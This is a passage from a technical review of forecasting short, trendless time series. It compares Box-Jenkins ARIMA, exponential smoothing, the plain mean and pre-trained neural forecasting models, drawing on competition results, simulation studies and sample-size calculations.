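In 1997 Makridakis and Hibon returned to the question and tested the parts of the method separately on all 1,001 series. This required software, so they first checked that software forecast as accurately as people. Three earlier studies had found automatic Box-Jenkins programs about as accurate as Andersen and Weiss, or more accurate. The commercial program that Makridakis and Hibon used closely matched the two analysts on the 111 series. An hour of an expert's attention therefore seems to have added no accuracy on average, although it might still help with a series that has an obvious error or jump. All these programs predate the Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm.

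They then changed one step at a time and compared the forecasts with held-back values:

| Change to the standard method | Effect on average percentage error |
|---|---|
| Adjust for seasonality first | Slightly lower at all horizons, but not statistically significant |
| Take logarithms or powers where needed | Very slightly lower, more so at long horizons; significant only at 18 steps |
| Fit a straight-line trend instead of differencing | Slightly higher at short horizons, slightly lower at the longest |
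| Use a damped or flat trend instead of differencing | Consistently lower |
| Always use AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) | Lower |
| Always use MA(1) or MA(2) | Higher at short horizons, lower at long ones |

The largest fault was how the method handled trend. A forecast from a differenced model can continue recent growth indefinitely, but few real trends continue so steadily. A damped trend levels off. For example, if a series has been growing by 1 a month and each future month's growth is 0.8 times the last, the forecast rises by at most 4, while the undamped forecast rises by 18 in eighteen months. Makridakis and Hibon tried four alternatives to differencing, including extending the smoothed level as a flat line, and all four beat it.

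They also found that when they took the trend from a good smoothing method, ARMA models were slightly more accurate than that method alone. So the ARMA part of Box-Jenkins had some value, which poor treatment of the trend had hidden.

Four of Prothero's series show how much of a model's fit can come from differencing. On series III, differencing accounted for 97.7% of the variance in the fitting period, and the ARMA model for only 0.5%. The figures were 90.6% and 4.9% for series I, and 55.9% and 12.0% for series IV. Series II was the only one where the ARMA model explained more than differencing, 48.5% against 15.7%. It was also the only series on which Box-Jenkins beat Holt-Winters at both horizons, though the margin was too small to mean much.

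The results for fixed models matter most to someone with a short series. Fitting the same model every time, whether AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1), to the seasonally adjusted data without checking autocorrelations gave forecasts at least as accurate as those from full identification. The software that followed the full method also had to find a model with random residuals, and Makridakis and Hibon conclude that this requirement is unnecessary for accurate forecasts. In practice the requirement excluded little, because at least one model could nearly always meet it.

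These findings agree with the simulations, in which a wrongly identified model often forecast about as well as the true one. Makridakis and Hibon do not explain why the MA models forecast poorly at short range. The models probably do so because they discard useful information when a series is persistent, since an MA(1) forecast uses past shocks for only one step ahead and an MA(2) forecast for two.

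### What follows if there is no trend

The 1997 results are averages over all 1,001 series, so we can only infer what they imply for a trendless series. If the main fault was differencing, an analyst can avoid it by keeping d at zero. Software that chooses d with the KPSS test can still difference a series unnecessarily, because the test wrongly rejects stationarity for some stationary series. An analyst with good reason to think the level is stable should therefore set d to zero by hand.

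Adding an ARMA model to a good trend forecast improved it only slightly, as theory would predict. This comparison is probably the closest these tests come to forecasting a series without a trend, because the ARMA model has only short-term correlation left to use. The gain might be larger on a series that never had a trend, since smoothing a trend also absorbs some of the correlation.

Single exponential smoothing did well in the competitions on series whose levels move, where it helps to follow recent values. When the level is fixed, it mostly follows noise. If the readings are white noise and α is 0.3, its mean squared error is about 18% higher than that of a forecast that uses the true mean. Estimating the mean from thirty readings adds only about 3%. The competition results are therefore no reason to prefer exponential smoothing to the mean or to an AR(1) model when the level is stable.

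### M3, M4 and M5

The textbook chapter *ARIMA models* reports that exponential smoothing regularly beat ARIMA in large competitions, including M2 in 1993 and M3 in 2000, and suggests that exponential smoothing is more robust. In M5, which used retail sales, ARIMA did well at forecasting quantiles, the percentiles of a forecast distribution.

The results of M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, were closer. The organisers combined two error measures into a score on which the seasonally adjusted naive forecast gets 1. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.903, very slightly better than automatic exponential smoothing at 0.908, and both improved on the naive forecast by nearly 10%. Automatic ARIMA software had changed a great deal by then, so M4 tested a different version of the method more than it contradicted the earlier results.

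Yearly series are a good source of evidence about short ones, because few organisations have many decades of records. On the 23,000 yearly series in M4, the average MASE was 3.40 for automatic ARIMA, 3.44 for automatic exponential smoothing and 3.97 for the naive forecast. These scores are too high for trendless series. Over the same six horizons, the naive forecast would average a MASE of about 1.3 on an AR(1) series with φ = 0.5 and about 1.8 on a random walk. A score near 4 means that many of the series kept moving in one direction, or changed much more in the test period than before. The near tie between ARIMA and exponential smoothing therefore mainly shows that they extrapolate trends about equally well.

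### Gaps in the evidence

The M-competition's figures suggest that it included few stationary series. Eighteen months ahead, a sensible ARMA forecast of a stationary series is practically equal to the mean, and the naive forecast's typical error should be about 41% larger than the ARMA forecast's. In the competition, the naive forecast's error was 10% smaller than Box-Jenkins's. Such an average could hide a few trendless series, as Gilchrist warned, but they can't have dominated it.

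An AR(1) model's benefit comes in the first step or two, so averaging over eighteen horizons would hide most of it even if every series were stationary. The one-step result is the relevant one for a forecaster who needs only next week's value.

The 24 methods in the M-competition also did not include the mean forecast. Omitting it was reasonable because the average of past values is a very poor forecast for a growing series, but it left out the most important comparison for a series that varies around a fixed level. *ARIMA models* recommends ARIMA for series with short-term correlation and no dominant trend or seasonality. This is plausible, but the competitions the chapter cites did not test it separately.

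A suitable test would take many short series without a trend or seasonality, set d to zero, and compare AR(1) forecasts with the mean one and two steps ahead. The researchers would have to choose the series using only the readings the model is fitted to. If they also required the held-back readings to stay near the old level, they would exclude every series whose level later moved, making both the mean and the AR(1) model look more reliable than they are.

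## Comparisons with pre-trained forecasting models

An ARIMA model's level, order and coefficients all have to come from the series itself. A pre-trained forecasting model is a large neural network already trained on many other series. It can forecast a new series without estimating any coefficients from it, which could be an advantage when the series has few readings.

### How a pre-trained model forecasts

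Google released TimesFM-3, one of the newest of these models, on 31 August 2026. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points from real and synthetic series. It rescales a series and cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive readings. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, relates the patches to one another and produces the whole forecast in one pass. It gives nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with the median as the point forecast. A series of 24 readings does not fill one patch, so the software pads it with zeros and masks them.

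*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, points out that estimating a separate model for each data set, the usual approach, is difficult when the series is short. A Bayesian calculation shows how experience of other series could help. Suppose the lag-one coefficients of other series average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 25 readings of a new series give an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. The average and the estimate are equally precise, so the best combined estimate is 0.35. If 250 readings gave the same estimate, the combined estimate would be 0.23, because the new data would far outweigh the experience of other series. A pre-trained network may learn to make a similar adjustment, although nobody can confirm this by inspecting 330 million parameters. The adjustment makes forecasts worse if the new series is unlike those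 in the training data.

### Why public benchmarks can mislead

Developers often train these models on public data, which may include the series that others later use to test them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which such leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. It also reports that one hourly traffic data set seems to be in both the training and test data of the original TimesFM. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) reports that all but one of the pre-trained models assessed on GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, had test data in their training sets.

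Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval. Overlap between training and test data is less likely to explain this result than earlier ones. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists a training collection that excludes the GIFT-Eval test sets, and Google also removed overlaps with a second benchmark. But the card gives no details of the synthetic series used in training.

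One remedy is to test a model only on data from after its training period, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Holding back whole data sets is less safe, because many developers do not publish their training data and later versions of a model may be trained on the test sets. Another remedy is to generate new series.

### A simulation study of TimesFM-3

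In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated series from nine known processes. Three were non-seasonal ARIMA processes, and two had seasonal patterns. The others were a level with a sudden jump, growth that levels off, intermittent demand, and an AR(1) process whose shocks change in variance. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200), or 7,200 in all. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

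They wrote down the processes, methods, tests and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before the first forecast. They did not register this protocol externally, so the only evidence for the timing is their own file records. Their first hypothesis was that ARIMA or exponential smoothing would beat TimesFM-3 wherever it was the right kind of model, most clearly at n = 24. The results contradicted this, so it seems unlikely that the design favoured TimesFM-3.

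Two of the processes, an AR(1) with φ = 0.7 and an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4, closely match the short stationary series discussed so far. Both vary around a mean of 100, with normal shocks. The table gives the average MASE over the twelve steps. The last column is an approximate calculation, because Ebrahim and colleagues did not include a mean forecast for these processes.

| Process | n | Naive | Automatic exponential smoothing | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 | Mean (calculated) |
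|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 24 | 1.646 | 1.568 | 1.485 | 1.417 | 1.42 |
| AR(1) | 48 | 1.625 | 1.570 | 1.415 | 1.381 | 1.36 |
| AR(1) | 96 | 1.626 | 1.564 | 1.324 | 1.307 | 1.33 |
| AR(1) | 200 | 1.615 | 1.576 | 1.266 | 1.254 | 1.31 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 24 | 1.905 | 1.886 | 1.708 | 1.675 | 1.57 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 48 | 1.838 | 1.834 | 1.575 | 1.518 | 1.51 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 96 | 1.810 | 1.811 | 1.517 | 1.455 | 1.47 |
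| ARMA(1,1) | 200 | 1.922 | 1.921 | 1.374 | 1.383 | 1.45 |

TimesFM-3 was 1% to 5% more accurate than automatic ARIMA in seven of the eight rows, but none of those differences was significant. In the last row, which covers the longest ARMA(1,1) series, automatic ARIMA was significantly more accurate. Only there did using the right kind of model give a detectable advantage.

Ebrahim and colleagues estimate that these tests would usually miss a difference below about 6% in a single row. TimesFM-3's lead averages about 2% over all eight rows. If each row is about as precise as the study's typical comparison, that lead is two to three standard errors, so TimesFM-3 was probably slightly more accurate overall.

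In a later experiment, Ebrahim and colleagues drew φ at random between 0.10 and 0.95 for each AR(1) series, and the accuracy of TimesFM-3 relative to automatic ARIMA hardly changed with either φ or n. All the series in the study were new, but TimesFM-3's synthetic training data may well have included many autoregressive series.

### What choosing the orders cost

Ebrahim and colleagues also ran ARIMA with the true orders (p, d and q), so the software estimated only the coefficients. On the AR(1) series with 24 readings, this version scored 1.351, better than TimesFM-3 at 1.417 and automatic ARIMA at 1.485. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at that length, choosing the orders automatically raised ARIMA's error by 9.9% to 13.9%. With the true orders, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and length.

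A forecaster rarely knows the true orders but can adopt a fixed policy of fitting an AR(1) model with d = 0, which has the true orders when the series is AR(1). The theory of estimation error already favoured this default for short stationary series. The result supports it only for AR(1) series, since the study did not fit AR(1) models to the ARMA(1,1) series.

Unnecessary differencing probably explains part of the gap between 1.351 and 1.485. Shin's figures for thirty readings suggest that the KPSS test with two lags would wrongly reject stationarity for roughly a fifth of AR(1) series with φ = 0.7. If automatic ARIMA differenced that many of the series here and forecast them about as badly as the naive method, its average score would rise by about 0.06, a little under half of the gap. Unnecessary AR and MA terms could account for the rest.

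### The missing mean forecast

The calculated column suggests that the plain average would have been a strong competitor. The column is derived from each process's autocorrelations, with an allowance for estimating the mean from n readings. The same calculation reproduces the naive forecast's eight scores to within 5%.

At n = 24 and n = 48, the mean forecast would probably have beaten automatic ARIMA and done about as well as TimesFM-3. With 200 readings, both models would have beaten the mean. Averaging the error over twelve steps helps the mean forecast, because an AR(1) model's advantage is largest at the first step. With φ = 0.7, even an AR(1) model with exactly known parameters has an error only about 4% lower than the mean forecast's over the twelve steps. A forecaster who needs only the next value could see a different ranking. Ebrahim and colleagues report accuracy by step only as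 an average over groups of processes.

They did include a mean forecast for intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values are zero and all values are independent, so ARMA terms are unnecessary. At n = 24, the root mean squared scaled error, a version of MASE based on squared errors, was 0.744 for the mean and 0.765 for automatic ARIMA. At n = 200, the two were almost equal, at 0.703 for the mean and 0.706 for automatic ARIMA.

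TimesFM-3's median forecast had a larger error on this measure, 0.806 at n = 24, although its MASE was much lower than automatic ARIMA's. Forecasting zero for every period gave an even lower MASE. MASE tends to be lowest for forecasts near the median, which here is close to zero, whereas squared error tends to be lowest for forecasts near the mean. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as its forecast, its squared-error score improved to 0.760, which was still worse than the plain mean's.

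### Prediction intervals

TimesFM-3's quantiles allow at most a nominal 80% interval, so the model can't directly supply a 95% one. Averaged over all nine processes, its 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at each of the four series lengths, including n = 24. Automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes at n = 24 and at least 80% from n = 96.

The study does not report coverage at n = 24 for each process separately. Averaged over the four series lengths, TimesFM-3 covered 81.7% of outcomes on both the AR(1) and the ARMA(1,1) series, while automatic ARIMA covered 77.7% on the AR(1) series and 76.6% on the ARMA(1,1) series. If ARIMA's coverage at the three longer lengths averaged 79% for both processes, its coverage at n = 24 was about 74% on the AR(1) series and 69% on the ARMA(1,1) series.

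TimesFM-3's good average hides some poor results. Across the 36 combinations of process and length, its coverage ranged from 58% to 92%.

### Jumps, seasons and long horizons

TimesFM-3 handled a jump in the level well when the series was long enough. The level drifted slowly, then jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the series. At n = 24, with only about seven readings after the jump, automatic exponential smoothing scored 0.766, automatic ARIMA 0.802 and TimesFM-3 0.807. At n = 48, TimesFM-3 did best, scoring 0.825 to exponential smoothing's 0.869 and ARIMA's 0.925. The jump inflated the classical methods' variance estimates, so their 80% intervals covered at least 96.6% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

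TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA nearly tied on the AR(1) series with changing variance. At n = 24, TimesFM-3 scored 1.321 and automatic ARIMA scored 1.372. From n = 48, their scores were within 1% of each other.

Across all nine processes, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and significantly worse in 9. Its main strength was avoiding very bad results, as its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. Automatic ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with only two cycles, where the software never chose a seasonal model. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

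The four other pre-trained models in the study were less consistent, with worst cases of 2.18 to 3.06. This matters to businesses because TimesFM-3's licence forbids commercial use, so a company would need a separate licence, an older model such as TimesFM-2.5, or a classical method.

At steps 25 to 48, automatic ARIMA had the better worst case. The growth process had levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and two other pre-trained models also forecast a decline. This failure is relevant to any series with a steady level.

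### The same methods on real series

Ebrahim and colleagues next took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and forecast the official 18-month test period. They repeated the test with only the last 24, 48 or 96 readings available. The average MASE was:

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
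| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex, another pre-trained model | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |

With 24 readings, TimesFM-3's error was 11% below automatic ARIMA's, though nobody tested whether this difference was significant. The gap shrank to 6% with 48 readings and 1% with the full history. The 11% gap probably overstates TimesFM-3's advantage on a non-seasonal series, because 24 months give ARIMA only two seasonal cycles. On the simulated AR(1) series of the same length, which have no seasonality, the gap was 5%. Averaging three classical forecasts removed more than half of the gap with 24 readings and all of it with 48.

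The M4 test data may overlap with the training data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 240 months. Google's documented training data for TimesFM-3 end in 2023. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not significant. The medians were close, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average, including short-term interest rates, where it extended the 2024 cuts much too far. The test shows that automatic ARIMA can match a new pre-trained model on data that the model cannot have memorised. But the series are long and mostly trending, so the test provides little evidence about short series.

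### Other tests by length

Few other recent tests separate short series from long ones. TempusBench includes tasks with as few as 12 readings, but its main tables pool all lengths. In its tests on single series, a tuned ARIMA model ranked 36th of 53 methods by overall win rate. Most of the methods above it were pre-trained models, with TiRex first. The results for Sundial, another pre-trained model, suggest some caution about this ranking. It came last, with a win rate of about 3%, yet Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found it among the most accurate models for Polish electricity demand 12 hours ahead. It may have been set up badly in one of the two studies.

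Michael and colleagues also varied the number of past values, using daily prices of an American share index fund. For one-day forecasts, the average error was 0.79% for a random walk with drift and 0.80% for TiRex. For five-day forecasts, extending the history from 25 to 509 days cut TiRex's error from 1.40% to 1.26%. The same change raised the running average's error from 2.50% to 14.83%, because the price has a long upward trend.

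Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared classical and pre-trained models on 30 data sets. Five of these had between 26 and 54 training values:

| Data set | Training values | Best pre-trained model, MASE | Best classical method, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 quarterly | 26 | 0.279 | 0.564 (ARIMA) |
| M4 monthly | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (ARIMA) |
| M3 monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |
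| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (exponential smoothing) |
| Dominick, weekly retail | 54 | 0.227 | 0.232 (ARIMA) |

The results vary too much to support a rule based on length alone. Each row represents a single series, which Jerome and Simon made by averaging up to 50 or 100 series from a collection. Averaging removes much of the noise that makes individual short series hard to forecast. The comparison also uses the best of six pre-trained models and the best of four classical methods, chosen after the results were known.

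Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pre-trained model if a series has fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality. They say the advantage is not guaranteed without seasonality. The Dominick series is the closest to the short stationary case. It has no measurable seasonality, and its lag-one autocorrelation is about 0.56, judging by the variability of its changes. ARIMA came within about 2% of the best pre-trained model on this series, but the test period allowed only two eight-week forecasts.

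A study of heart-rate variability included the mean forecast. Peräkylä, Sohrab and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Heart Rate Variability Forecasting from Consumer Wearables*, used smartwatch readings from 49 healthy people, taken every five minutes. They forecast up to 24 steps ahead from 32 or 64 readings and did not test ARIMA. Averages over all horizons were:

| Method | MASE, 32 readings | RMSE, 32 readings | MASE, 64 readings | RMSE, 64 readings |
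|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 | 26.04 | 0.85 | 25.80 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.84 | 26.18 | 0.84 | 26.34 |
| MOIRAI | 0.87 | 26.68 | 0.85 | 26.34 |
| TimesFM (first version) | 0.84 | 26.55 | 0.81 | 26.41 |
| Chronos | 0.82 | 25.64 | 0.82 | 26.24 |

Peräkylä and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained models beat the traditional methods, but their results vary by model and measure. By MASE, Chronos beat the mean by about 6% with 32 readings and 4% with 64, while MOIRAI did no better than the mean at either length. By RMSE, the mean beat every other method with 64 readings.

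This may be partly because Chronos and MOIRAI forecast the median, which suits a measure based on absolute errors, such as MASE. If the readings are skewed, the median of the past values would be a fairer simple baseline than their mean. The tests also overstate the significance of the results, because they treat the 24 horizons as independent although they come from the same series.

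## How many observations are enough, and what to do with fewer

The best-known minimum for a Box-Jenkins model is 50 observations. Other sources give 30, 40 or 100, and several statisticians reject all such numbers.

### Where the numbers come from

Box and Jenkins thought a useful estimate of the autocorrelations would usually take at least 50 observations. Later writers made this a condition for using the method at all. NCSS's *The Box-Jenkins Method*, a software manual that summarises the 1976 edition of their book, recommends the method for series of at least 50 observations. Columbia Public Health's *Box-Jenkins Methodology* puts the minimum at 50 to 100. Granger and Newbold recommended at least 40 to 50, according to Estima, the company behind the forecasting program RATS. SAS's *Data Requirements* sets the minimum at 30 because parameter estimates from fewer observations "might be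 poor".

The standard error of an autocorrelation falls gradually as the series gets longer, from about 0.18 with 30 observations to 0.14 with 50 and 0.10 with 100, so none of these lengths is a sharp cutoff.

Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, conclude that there are no simple rules, because the amount of data needed depends on how much random variation it contains. The section *Forecasting very short time series* in Hyndman's textbook calls the published minimums "misleading and unsubstantiated in theory or practice" and finds no justification for a minimum of 30 observations. The only theoretical limit is that a model needs more observations than parameters. An AR(1) model has three parameters (φ, the constant and the variance of the shocks), so *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data* gives its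 minimum as four observations, but cautions that noisy data need many more.

Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) write in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* that the minimum of 50 observations "has no empirical basis" and has never been formally tested. This slightly overstates the case, given Velicer and Harrop's experiment and White's simulations. But those studies measured how well people identify models and how reliable the autocorrelations are, and neither found a length at which forecasts become good enough.

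For a stationary series, the number of observations needed depends on how strong the autocorrelation is and what the forecaster wants to do with it, not on the size of the shocks. If every shock were ten times as large, the series would vary ten times as much, but φ could be estimated just as precisely, because its standard error depends only on φ and n. The table gives the approximate number needed for three purposes, calculated from the formulas for bias and estimation error.

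| True φ | AR(1) beats the mean one step ahead, on average | Even chance that r(1) falls outside the white-noise band | Standard error of φ falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 120 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 60 | 91 |
| 0.5 | fewer than 10 | 27 | 75 |

A minimum of 50 observations is therefore too low for measuring φ precisely and higher than necessary for improving next week's forecast. The first column matters most for forecasting, but it assumes that the forecaster always fits an AR(1) model. A forecaster who first has to decide whether the series is autocorrelated needs more data.

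### How AICc limits the model

Hyndman's textbook recommends choosing the model by AICc, which estimates how accurate one-step forecasts will be on new data without holding any readings back. Take fifteen readings and compare the plain mean with an AR(1) model. The mean model has two parameters, counting the variance, and the AR(1) model has three. Their penalties are

mean: 4 + 12/12 = 5.00

AR(1): 6 + 24/11 = 8.18

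The AR(1) term must therefore reduce the misfit by at least 3.18. It reduces the misfit by about −n log(1 − r(1)²), so it pays for itself only if

r(1)² > 1 − e^(−3.18/15) = 0.19

which means an autocorrelation of more than 0.44 in size. The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths. The last column gives the lag-two partial autocorrelation that would justify a second AR term.

| n | Extra penalty for the AR(1) term | Threshold, AICc | Threshold, plain AIC | White-noise band | Threshold for a second AR term, AICc |
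|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 3.18 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 2.79 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 2.48 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 2.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The ten help-desk readings had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.53. Plain AIC would select an AR(1) model for them, but AICc would select a model with only a mean. With five readings, the autocorrelation would have to reach 0.99 for AICc to select an AR(1) model, and with four, the theoretical minimum, the AICc penalty for that model is infinite.

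Requiring r(1) to pass the threshold can rule out an AR(1) model that would forecast better than the mean. Sample autocorrelations are too low on average, so with fifteen readings the true φ has to be roughly 0.7 before r(1) has an even chance of passing. The model already forecasts better than the mean once φ exceeds about 1/√n, or 0.26.

Hyndman ran automatic ARIMA on the 144 M-competition series with fewer than 20 observations. He published the counts in the textbook and in the Hyndsight blog post *Fitting models to short time series*.

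| Fitted coefficients | Series, textbook | Series, blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 32 |
| 1 | 73 | 95 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ on 22 series, perhaps because the software changed between the runs. In both, 88% of the models had at most one coefficient. The script counts the constant as a coefficient, so a plain mean forecast and a random walk with drift have one each, and you can't tell from these figures how many models contained an AR or MA term. The check shows that the software chose small models, but Hyndman did not compare their forecasts with later values, so it doesn't show whether they forecast well.

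AICc also can't prevent mistakes when the software tries many models. R-bloggers' *Detecting patterns in white noise* (2024) reports an experiment in which automatic ARIMA found structure in 37.9% of white-noise series. It added non-seasonal terms to 24.8% of all the series and seasonal terms to 18.0%. Automatic exponential smoothing found structure in only 2.4%. The simplest protection is to restrict the candidates. If they are only the mean and an AR(1) model, AICc wrongly selects the AR(1) model for about 11% of white-noise series with thirty readings and 7% with fifteen.

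### A procedure for a short series without a trend

A forecaster can plot the readings and look for jumps. Schaffer and colleagues start with a plot, build any known outside cause of an extreme value into the model, and treat automatic selection as only a tool. In their example of 48 monthly counts of Australian prescriptions, they saw a trend and a seasonal pattern, set the differencing by hand, and let the software choose the rest. A forecaster whose plot shows neither pattern can also set d by hand, to zero.

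If the level seems to have jumped, the forecaster must decide whether to discard the older readings. Suppose the level may have jumped halfway through thirty independent readings. The mean of all thirty is off by half the jump, while the mean of the last fifteen is centred on the right level but has twice the variance. Discarding the first half improves the forecast if the true jump is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two halves' means. If the readings have a standard deviation of 4, that standard error is only about 1.5 units.

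But the forecaster sees only the estimated jump, and a difference of one standard error or more occurs by chance in about a third of series whose level never moved. Searching for the most convincing break point makes false alarms more likely. It is safer to discard readings only if the jump has a known cause, such as a new opening time, or if the difference is several standard errors.

The mean is a sensible default because it requires no decision about autocorrelation. The one alternative worth trying is an AR(1) model, which in theory forecasts the next reading better unless φ is small. There is little reason to add an MA(1) model because, as Estima notes, models with nearly the same fit usually give nearly the same forecasts.

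**A rolling test is worth running, but it shouldn't choose the model.** With thirty readings, you fit both models to the first twenty and forecast the twenty-first. You then add that reading, refit both models and forecast the twenty-second. Continuing through the thirtieth reading gives ten out-of-sample one-step errors for each model.

Ten errors are too few to choose between the mean and AR(1). The AR(1) model wins the test, roughly speaking, if the autocorrelation in the last ten readings is more than half the fitted φ, and an autocorrelation from ten readings has a standard error of about 0.3. AICc uses all thirty readings and is right more often. The approximate chances of picking the right model, assuming normal shocks, are:

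| True series | AICc on thirty readings | Smaller squared error in ten rolling forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 90% | 60% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 80% | 75% |

Even fifty errors may not show which of two models forecasts better. Estima's manual describes a rolling test on a quarterly American interest-rate spread, with two models re-estimated before each of the last fifty forecasts. One had seven AR terms and the other had two AR and two MA terms. Their errors differed only slightly. The test also made both models look more accurate than they were, because the analyst had chosen them using the whole series, including the fifty quarters held back. In a proper test, every decision that depends on the data has to be made again at each step.

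A rolling test is more useful for finding large faults. If nine or ten of the ten AR(1) errors have the same sign, the level has probably moved. This would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, or slightly more often because the mean is estimated. Including the naive forecast also helps. On white noise, the naive forecast would beat the mean over ten forecasts in fewer than one series in ten, so a clear win for it suggests strong persistence or a wandering level.

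**The forecaster can average the mean and AR(1) forecasts instead of choosing between them.** Weighting them equally is the same as halving the estimate of φ. The table gives the expected increase in one-step mean squared error for 25 readings, as a percentage of the shock variance. It uses the same approximations as the earlier comparison of selection rules.

| True φ | Always the mean | Always AR(1) | Choose by AICc | Average the two |
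|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

The average does better than choosing by AICc unless the autocorrelation is strong. It is the best of the four for φ between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 25 readings give little indication of which model to prefer. In the worked example, with thirty weekly readings, the mean forecast is 50 and the AR(1) forecast for next week is 52.7, so their average is about 51.4.

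Each model's weight can also be set in proportion to e^(−AICc/2). In the worked example, the AICc was 94.4 for the mean and 90.1 for AR(1), which gives AR(1) about 90% of the weight and a forecast of 52.4. These weights shift toward AR(1) when autocorrelation is strong, but also when the estimate of φ is high by chance, so equal weights are more cautious.

**A short series needs a wider interval.** If the series is white noise with normal shocks, the exact prediction interval extends on each side of the sample mean by the standard deviation (with divisor n − 1) times √(1 + 1/n) times the multiplier from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval calculated this way is wider than the usual ±1.96 standard deviations by 6% with thirty readings, 13% with fifteen and 21% with ten. Positive autocorrelation makes the mean less certain. If φ is 0.5, the factor √(1 + 1/n) becomes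 about √(1 + 3/n) for forecasts far ahead. For next week's forecast in the worked example, ±9 is reasonable. Bootstrap intervals are an alternative when the residuals are clearly skewed.

The forecast horizon should be short, and after two steps the forecaster can use the mean alone. If decisions depend on readings further ahead, forecasting again whenever a new reading arrives is a better use of time than refining the model, because a change in the level then shows up sooner.

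### Borrowing from other series

When a series is too short to determine φ, a Bayesian prior based on similar series can supply some of the missing information, as in the earlier calculation that illustrated pre-trained models. Averaging the mean and AR(1) forecasts halves the estimate of φ. With 25 readings, this is roughly equivalent to using a prior in which φ averages zero across similar series, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the forecaster should keep 80% of the estimate instead of half.

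Hyndsight mentions a related technique, the LASSO, which penalises large coefficients and sets some of them to zero. It can fit a model with more parameters than observations, though Hyndman warns that such a model won't necessarily forecast well.

A forecaster with several series can estimate the typical φ instead of assuming it. If twenty branch offices each have fifteen weekly readings and a true φ of 0.4, one branch's estimate has a standard error of about 0.24. The average of all twenty has a standard error of only 0.05, if the branches' shocks are independent. But the average is too low. The least-squares bias at this length is −(1 + 3φ)/15, or about −0.15, and averaging doesn't reduce it, because the forecaster has to estimate each branch's mean separately. The twenty estimates will average about 0.25.

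The forecaster can undo most of this by solving the bias formula for φ:

φ = (0.253 + 1/15) / (1 − 3/15) = 0.40

For a single short series, this correction often adds random error that outweighs its benefit. For the pooled estimate, it raises the standard error only from 0.05 to about 0.07. Each branch should still keep its own mean, since large and small offices have different levels.

Pooling makes forecasts worse if φ differs greatly between branches. If the true values of φ have a standard deviation of 0.1 across branches, a branch's own estimate should get about 15% of the weight and the pooled value the rest. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the branch's own estimate should get about 60%. Branches that share shocks, such as a public holiday or a regional power cut, also provide less information than the same number of independent branches.

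### Learning the settings from other series

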